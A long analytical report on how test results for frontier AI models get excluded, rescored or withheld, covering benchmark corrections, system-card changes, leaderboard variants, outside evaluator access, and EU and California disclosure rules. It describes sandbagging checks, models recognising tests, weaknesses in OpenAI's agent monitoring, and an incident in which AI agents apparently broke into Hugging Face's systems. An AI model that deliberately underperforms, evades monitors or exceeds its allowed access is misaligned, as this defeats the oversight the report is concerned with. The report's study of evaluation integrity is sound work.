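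Epoch AI lost far less of FrontierMath's coverage by repairing faulty problems than it would have by removing them all. It had also flagged problems across the whole benchmark, not just those a particular model failed. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Backlist's collection of posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that Epoch AI recalculated scores for a selection of notable models. Scores on FrontierMath v2 were higher across the board, while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This pattern suggests that errors in the old version had made models look worse at mathematics without much favouring one over another. The old version is still online, so readers can compare the two.

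A smaller correction in January 2026 shows why testers should keep old answers. Epoch AI had found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, only the grader was wrong, so staff regraded the stored answers and gave five model configurations credit. In the other, the question itself was faulty, so regrading the old answers wouldn't have helped. Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10 per cent on Tier 4, and two configurations got it right. It did not rerun the problem for lower-scoring models, which were the least likely to solve it.

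### Changes in safety tables

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), like the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, replaces older, easier safety tests with harder ones based on challenging conversations with real users. OpenAI reports the share of answers that don't break its rules. The same table includes scores for three earlier models, so readers can compare all four on the harder tests.

Readers can still draw wrong conclusions when comparing two cards, because the older models' scores again come from their latest versions. OpenAI also merged the "harassment" category into "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test. Readers can still track the renamed category, but they can no longer tell whether a model got worse at handling harassment while improving on other hate.

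The new table includes bad results. The score for gore fell from 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.703 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. OpenAI marks both changes as statistically significant.

The card's biological safety tests are a clearer case of a scoring change that followed a bad result. On a set of hard, artificially written requests, GPT-5.5 Instant gave an acceptable response 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI says that, because of this drop, it reran the tests with its automated safety monitors included. The score rose to 92.3 per cent.

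OpenAI first calculated a failure rate of 51.9 per cent for the model without its monitors. After seeing that result, it decided to calculate the rate with the monitors, which ordinary users get together with the model, and found 7.7 per cent. If the card had included only the second figure, readers would not have seen the higher rate.

OpenAI also reports two scores for a test of practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model sometimes refuses to answer or gives a deliberately incomplete answer. It scores slightly above the experts' benchmark of 80 per cent if those responses count as successes, and below it if they don't. This resembles METR's problem with cheating, because evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer.

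Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications. It did not publish a best or worst case for the missing six, which leaves a 15-percentage-point range of possible scores on the full set. The omission probably did no harm, because OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability anyway and applied the corresponding safeguards. It would matter much more for a model just below the High threshold.

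### Item counts in cyber tests

The number of items in a cyber test can change greatly between releases. Many of these tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Others use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The figures for the two older models come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

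| Model | Capture-the-flag challenges | Cyber ranges | Other cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 58 in five groups | 3 | 39 challenges from the Cybench benchmark |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 100 at three levels of difficulty | 2 | None listed |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (2026) | Professional level only | 13 | 34 of 40 challenges from CVE-Bench |

OpenAI went from three levels of difficulty to one in its capture-the-flag challenges, which is reasonable because recent models solve the easier ones. But the scores for o3 and GPT-5.5 Instant are now averages over different kinds of task. Dropping the easier challenges would usually lower a model's reported score even if its skill was the same.

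Anthropic's tests had five groups of challenges, the largest with 22 on cryptography and the smallest with 4 on networks. Removing one network challenge would change that group's score by up to 25 percentage points, depending on how many of the others the model solved, but would barely affect the total. Readers would not see this change in a card that gave only the total. The counts in one card do not show that Anthropic removed any challenges, because the company may have planned those numbers.

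OpenAI's card lists the result for each of the 13 cyber ranges, so readers can recalculate the total. GPT-5.5 Instant and the older GPT-5.3-Codex both passed 10 of the 13, or 76.9 per cent. They failed two of the same ranges, and each failed one that the other passed. GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic exercise in setting up covert communications but passed an expanded version of it. If the basic version were later found to be broken and removed, GPT-5.5 Instant's score would rise to 83.3 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex's would fall to 75 per cent.

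### A sample of 1,000 transcripts

A developer can also check only some of the transcripts from a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Sandbagging on a test of dangerous skills would make the model look safer than it is, even if no test items were removed.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's procedure for checking whether the model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a version trained only to be helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then reviewed every case with a nonzero sandbagging score or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for other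 concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

Random selection is a strength because nobody could pick the transcripts that looked best. By the rule of three, zero cases in 1,000 would put the upper limit on the rate of sandbagging at 0.3 per cent for the mixture of models. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final model, the limit for that model would be 1.2 per cent. Both limits cover only sandbagging that the grader can recognise, and a person reviewed only the cases the grader had flagged.

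Anthropic also examined cases where scores fell sharply between earlier and later snapshots and found no serious problem. But it acknowledges that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions in its text. thezvi thinks comparing related skills is a better defence, because testers should be suspicious of a model that does well in ordinary biology but strangely badly in dangerous biology.

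### Private variants on a public leaderboard

In all these cases, the organisation that ran or used the test reported the change. Outsiders documented a different practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores, and on the usual scale a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the comparisons.

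*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a small group of companies could test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. The paper counted as many as 27 private variants from one company.

Trying many variants raises the best score even if none is really better, just as running a safety test five times and publishing the best result would. The scoring method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and picking the highest score breaks that assumption. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered their own variants on the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical or only slightly different variants.

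LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, rejected the conclusions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it pointed out that its rules for testing before release had been in place since March 2024, and said it would explicitly allow every company to test several variants. It also argued that the bias disappears quickly as new users vote.

That argument is right about luck. LMArena required 2,000 votes before announcing a score. If a variant was lucky in those votes and then received another 8,000, the lucky votes would make up only a fifth of the total. But the score could still be too high on launch day, when publicity is greatest. The argument also doesn't apply to system cards, because a company usually publishes a safety result once and no later votes correct it.

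LMArena also argued, as quoted in The Decoder, that if testing before release helps companies build models that people prefer, "that's a positive thing". This is a fair point when the versions really differ and the company releases the one it tested. A company should also choose the safer snapshot in safety testing, but it should test that snapshot again on fresh scenarios before publishing a failure rate.

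The rules have since become stricter. In September 2025 LMArena (2025) announced that it would record changes to its scoring method in a public changelog. The platform is now called Arena, and its rules, updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), require a company to confirm in writing that the version it tested before release is the one it will release. If the two differ, or the model isn't public within two weeks of its score, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until a new evaluation. These rules prevent a company from earning a score with one model and releasing another, but they don't correct for the number of variants it tried first.

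### Disclosure and recalculation

The cases fall into three groups, according to who reported the change and whether readers received a recalculated result.

| Group | Case | Kind of test | What readers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed with a recalculation | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Capability, relevant to a safety threshold | Estimates under three scoring rules |
| Disclosed with a recalculation | GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified | Capability | Scores with the 23 problems omitted and counted as failures |
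| Disclosed with a recalculation | FrontierMath corrections | Capability | New scores for selected models |
| Disclosed with a recalculation | GPT-5.5 Instant's biological tests | Safety and dangerous capability | Scores with and without monitors, and with refusals counted both ways |
| Disclosed without one | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Capability | A list of the 23 omitted problems |
| Disclosed without one | OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | Capability, used in safety decisions | Estimates of how many problems were faulty |
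| Disclosed without one | GPT-5.5 Instant on CVE-Bench | Dangerous capability | The number of challenges run and the total |
| Found by outsiders | Private variants on Chatbot Arena | Capability, judged by user preference | Simulations and experiments by the researchers |

Disclosed cases cannot show how common undisclosed ones are. If a company quietly drops a test, the table omits the case unless somebody notices. Researchers studying Chatbot Arena could enter their own models and see how the scores changed, but outsiders cannot examine a company's private safety tests this way.

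## What outside evaluators can inspect and publish

An outsider with the company's files could find the 50 scenarios missing from the hypothetical test. Most outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, instead get access to a model and run their own tests on it. They may find failures the company missed, but will rarely learn of one the company saw and left out.

### What it takes to find a removed failure

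Suppose an evaluator doubts the published failure rate of 2.0 per cent (7 of 350) and repeats the test with 400 new scenarios. The model fails 18 of them, or 4.5 per cent. The company would have reported the same rate if it had kept the 30 scenarios it declared invalid. But even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time, and the company could reply that the new scenarios are harder. The evaluator would have reason to suspect that someone had removed scenarios but could not prove it.

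The company's original test plan would show that the team had meant to count 400 scenarios. A complete list of runs would show that 50 were left out because 20 crashed and reviewers removed 30 after grading, including 10 failures. It would also include any times the team ran the test without publishing the results. With the raw transcripts, the evaluator could judge whether the 30 scenarios were really broken and whether the crashes had cut off long, harmful answers. This would help the public only if the evaluator could report the gap, or at least report that it had asked for the list and not received it.

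A complete list of runs matters more than a large number of transcripts. An evaluator who reads 40 of the 400 runs, chosen at random, has about a 66 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 10 removed failures, and reading 100 raises that to about 95 per cent. If the company supplies only the 350 runs behind the published rate, the evaluator will see none of these failures, even after reading every run.

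### Access levels and assurance levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three aspects: how much of the model evaluators can examine, how much the company tells them, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can examine the whole system and retrain the model.

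The paper combines these into three access levels, which are meant to match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
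| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | More innovative processes |

Deeper access to the model helps evaluators find dangerous skills that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. It is much less useful for finding exclusions, because someone could study every part of the model and never learn that a reviewer had dropped 30 scenarios. To find exclusions, evaluators need information about the company's tests. Charnock and colleagues include internal evaluation results in their "information" category, but a company could share full results for 350 scenarios without mentioning the other 50.

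They also recommend stable access, which means letting outsiders keep using a model version after the developer has replaced it. Outsiders could then repeat the published runs, which would make it harder for the developer to report only its best ones.

OpenAI has let outsiders review its own tests at least once. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI shared its methods and records of the test runs with outside reviewers over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is a good precedent for an exclusion log, although it dealt with advice on methods rather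 than removed results.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 48 authors and proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. Wide access doesn't guarantee high assurance, because an evaluator can still do too little with it to justify much confidence.

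Apollo Research has proposed outside assessments of whole training runs, with three tiers. At the lowest tier, evaluators test intermediate snapshots; at the next, they examine the training data and transcripts; and at the highest, they review what the developer did whenever it saw a warning sign. MINT Research says the highest tier would document every branch in training, every change to the data, and what the developer had seen beforehand. Evaluators doing such a review would have found the early snapshot that the invented company left out of its scam test results.

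Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two reasons hold whoever does the evaluation.

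### Days or weeks to test

Outside evaluators often get very little time to test a model before deployment. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong.

| Model | Evaluator | Testing period |
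|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the periods in the table is that long, although METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Many companies and evaluators don't disclose a duration, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

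When outside evaluators get access to a model shortly before release, the system card may lack their assessment. Apollo Research received one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Readers know this because Anthropic disclosed it in the card. If Anthropic had left Apollo out, readers could not have told from the card that Apollo had been asked to test the model.

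Charnock and colleagues note that developers' staff have to supervise longer tests, which can also interfere with release schedules. Assessments of training runs largely avoid the scheduling problem because they can take place during training.

Even evaluators with access to transcripts may not have time to read them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they spent two days on OpenAI's premises at first, and six in total after two more visits. They reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. That is more than 70 transcripts per researcher per day, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident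 or missing key details.

The scope the researchers agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. They could examine what the agents did in July, but not whether an earlier test had shown the same tendency.

### Who approves the evaluators' reports

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

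The broad definition of confidential information includes the output of any model version that the public can't use on the proposed publication date, so results from an early snapshot remain confidential after the final version comes out. Outsiders often test early snapshots. For example, METR tested one of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two of GPT-5.5. If a snapshot did badly and OpenAI then trained the model further, an evaluator under these terms would need written permission to publish the bad result.

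The terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what it had promised not to disclose. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most users will have switched to newer models.

In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was unusually open about the terms it worked under. It had a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two organisations informally understood that the review would cover confidentiality and intellectual property, not conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

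METR also explains that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI may well have acted properly, but that depended on its goodwill, and readers wouldn't have known it could block such conclusions if METR hadn't disclosed this.

For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR had the full record of the tasks it ran itself, but it also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The post's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include the runs behind those scores. If OpenAI had left out any runs, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

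Other companies have had similar control over what METR publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and could use non-public information in the public report only if the company approved it.

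OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

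OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators, METR and Redwood, had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had been free to do so in some earlier evaluations. Under this agreement, readers can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI removed nothing or removed the most worrying finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

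### The agreements of 16 November 2026

OpenAI's next agreements gave at least one evaluator that freedom. On 16 November 2026 the company announced it had signed with four organisations for the first phase of an embedded evaluator programme, in which outside assessors work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
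|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and snapshots, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records, some staff | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
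| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and relevant results, safety case documents, some staff | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's job comes closest to finding failures that are missing from the evaluation records. It will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether a model behaves as intended after the later stages of training. A review of their coverage could expose a hazard that no scenario tests, such as the two untested categories in the earlier example, and a review of their quality could show that a grader mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones.

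Transluce could find the 30 excluded scenarios only if OpenAI counts every run as "relevant results", including those removed before counting. Transluce could then recalculate the published rate. If the term covers only the results in the final table, Transluce could still find faults in the test but could not tell what had been removed.

Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include a withheld model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access to the evaluations and information on how the results affect release decisions. Transluce could then compare what the testers found with what the approvers saw.

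METR's access to transcripts is valuable because the transcripts come from training as well as tests. Within the chosen run, METR can decide for itself what to search for. If the model had deceived users repeatedly in training but passed a later test of 350 scenarios, METR could find the earlier behaviour and ask why the test had missed it.

Apollo Research has the most detailed publication rights. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

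If OpenAI gave Apollo the 350 counted runs but withheld the list of all 400 on security grounds, Apollo could tell readers that it hadn't seen the full list and that the 2.0 per cent failure rate might therefore be too low. Readers wouldn't learn about the 10 other failures, but they would know not to rely on that rate. METR and Redwood could not have given readers a similar warning about a redaction in July.

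Conversations with staff come under stricter rules. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team dropped 30 scenarios. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the runs, Apollo can't report the dropped scenarios, but it may report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

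The engineer may also be hard to reach. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. An employee worried about both an exclusion and their job would probably not contact them.

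### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Soon afterwards, Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

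Critics say the November agreements fall well short of the promise. In an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging tool. Slack could be more useful than the model itself for finding exclusions, because colleagues are likely to discuss a disputed scenario there before anyone writes a formal reason for dropping it.

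Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI concedes part of the criticism in a footnote to its announcement, which describes METR's scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

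thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could examine a model thoroughly and never learn whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the results, for instance. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents as well.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also see the agreements as a retreat, and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised more. All three are in dispute with their former employer, but Balesni is describing something he says he saw, and his account fits the published terms.

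By December some of the assessors had joined the outside critics. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", whereas Apollo's announcement had listed training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce said that its pilot did not offer employee-level access either. The assessors' complaints are more persuasive than those of outside critics because the assessors chose to take part and have reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

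OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, according to the report on Boise State Public Radio's website. In the announcement, it said its protocols balance deep access with other needs, including security and confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September.

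The security concern is partly justified. According to The Straits Times, AI companies fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and METR works with several companies. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could carry such knowledge between clients unintentionally. They suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, on-site reading rooms and logs of every file opened. OpenAI used an escort and its own devices in the July pilot, which shows that it can give outsiders supervised access to its code.

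Those safeguards could also cover Slack and the test records, but an evaluator who has read something secret in a locked room still can't publish it. The need for secrecy is a reason to redact a training method from the report, but a much weaker reason to stop an evaluator from saying that something was redacted.

Anthropic made its pledge first, but the pledge is harder to judge because critics have compared only OpenAI's terms with the September promises. The outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a separate arrangement. To compare the two companies' programmes, readers would need to know which staff and files the evaluators can reach, and whether they can report being refused access.

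### Payment and selection

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators compensation, either money, free use of its models or both, and some decline it. OpenAI says the compensation never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator can still hope that the company will invite it back.

A company's power to choose its evaluator may matter more than the fee it pays. Brundage has suggested paying for audits from an industry-wide fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

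It can be hard to tell an assessor from a contractor. Goodfire, for example, will monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but it probably doesn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's published results.

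### A test whose questions Google could not see

In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried an arrangement that let the evaluator keep control of the test. When outsiders test a model through the company's usual interface, the company receives their questions and could train later models on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but developers almost never give them the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

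The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AVERI's questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. According to MINT Research, both sides first approved the code that would run in the enclave and agreed who would receive the result. The hardware then produced a signed statement identifying the code. The model and questions entered the enclave encrypted, the model answered, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

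The protection was incomplete because AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, which stayed proprietary, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement about the code. The test also used only one inexpensive model on a single chip. The project estimated that encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

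The main advantage for the evaluation record is that AVERI held the questions, the answers and the grades, so Google could not have removed a question because its model had failed it, or prepared the model for questions the company had never seen. The method does not show anything about Google's own safety tests, where the company still decides which results count toward the total. The public did not learn how Gemini scored, because AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report.

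## What laws and government agreements require

Outside evaluators get access only if the company agrees, but a law could require the company to keep its test records and disclose them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. Five questions about these rules matter when a failure is missing from the record: whether the company must publish results, how long it must keep records, who must approve them, whether an outsider must check them, and whether the state can punish a misleading omission.

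Suppose the company from the earlier example publishes a failure rate of 2.0 per cent (7 of 350) and does not mention that its reviewers removed 30 graded scenarios as invalid, 10 of which had been graded as failures. With those 30 included, the rate would be 4.5 per cent. How the laws apply to this case is this report's own analysis, and a regulator or court could read the texts differently.

The laws cover only certain dangers, so this section assumes that the scenarios test whether the model gives expert help with biological weapons. The three state acts probably wouldn't cover the scam test, because they define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of one of a few listed kinds.

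### Full results for the EU regulator

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a company can meet this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

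A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company supplies an interim report. The full report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and explain how the company ran and scored each test. The company can redact this version only where national security law requires it.

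If the Model Report covers only the 350 counted scenarios, the company has arguably breached this duty, because the 10 removed failures are also results. The company's best defence is that a broken scenario provides no evidence about risk, so its grade is not "relevant". But under the code, readers should also interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That favours disclosure, since the AI Office can't judge whether 30 scenarios were broken if it doesn't know they existed.

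The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the company drew five from all 380 graded scenarios, it would have about a 34 per cent chance of including a removed scenario and about a one in eight chance of including a removed failure. If it drew them from the 350 counted scenarios, both chances would be zero. The code does not specify which set to draw from. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but this could include removed scenarios only if the company drew it from the full set.

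The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. According to the chapter, the AI Act itself requires this documentation for models with systemic risk, so companies with such models are legally required to document their evaluations even if they haven't signed the code.

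The code also requires companies to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but it doesn't define the term. Removing 30 scenarios, which more than halved the failure rate, seems like a key decision, though the reviewers may have seen it as tidying up. The ten-year rule may not apply to these decisions, because it appears earlier in the text and refers to the descriptions. Companies may also wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it, so a team could have to explain its exclusions from memory.

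The code's rules on approval are more specific about roles than about signatures. A company can satisfy them by giving oversight to a board committee or similar body, day-to-day management of risk to executives in research or products, and monitoring to an executive who runs neither. Someone must also assure the board, with support from internal audit, that this system works. Nobody has to certify that 350 was the right denominator, though the monitoring executive would be well placed to question the 30 removals.

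Qualified independent evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can go without them if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The evaluators don't audit the company's count, but they are entitled to past evaluation results "as appropriate", which could include all 380 grades.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. A company must publish a summary of its Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can give results at a high level. The company could therefore give the AI Office all 380 results and publish a rate based on only 350 of them without clearly breaching the code.

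Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, including by requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission would have its clearest case if it asked how many scenarios the company had graded and the company answered 350.

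### California's rule on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main testing duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these large developers releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can include in a system card.

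A summary doesn't have to include item counts. The act also requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not those they tested it in, so a card could comply without showing that Hindi requests were missing from the scam test.

The rule most relevant to the 30 scenarios is the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. California's Attorney General could argue that "2.0 per cent of 350 scenarios" is literally true but misleading, because readers will assume the company counted every scenario it graded. The company could reply that a test score is a statement about a model's behaviour, not about catastrophic risk.

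The difference between 2.0 and 4.5 per cent would also have to be material. It probably would be if the company had promised not to release any model that failed more than 3 per cent of the time. If the limit were 10 per cent, the Attorney General would find it harder to show that the difference was material.

The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill. If the team wrote its rule for invalid scenarios before grading, that would support the company's defence. Evidence that reviewers had looked for faults only in the failures would weaken the defence, although they could still have acted in good faith.

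SB 53 sets no general retention period for test records. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the text it removed for five years. But if the 30 scenarios were never in the document, the company had nothing to redact. It could delete the scenarios' transcripts soon after launch without clearly breaching the act, although it would ordinarily have to preserve them as evidence once it expected a lawsuit.

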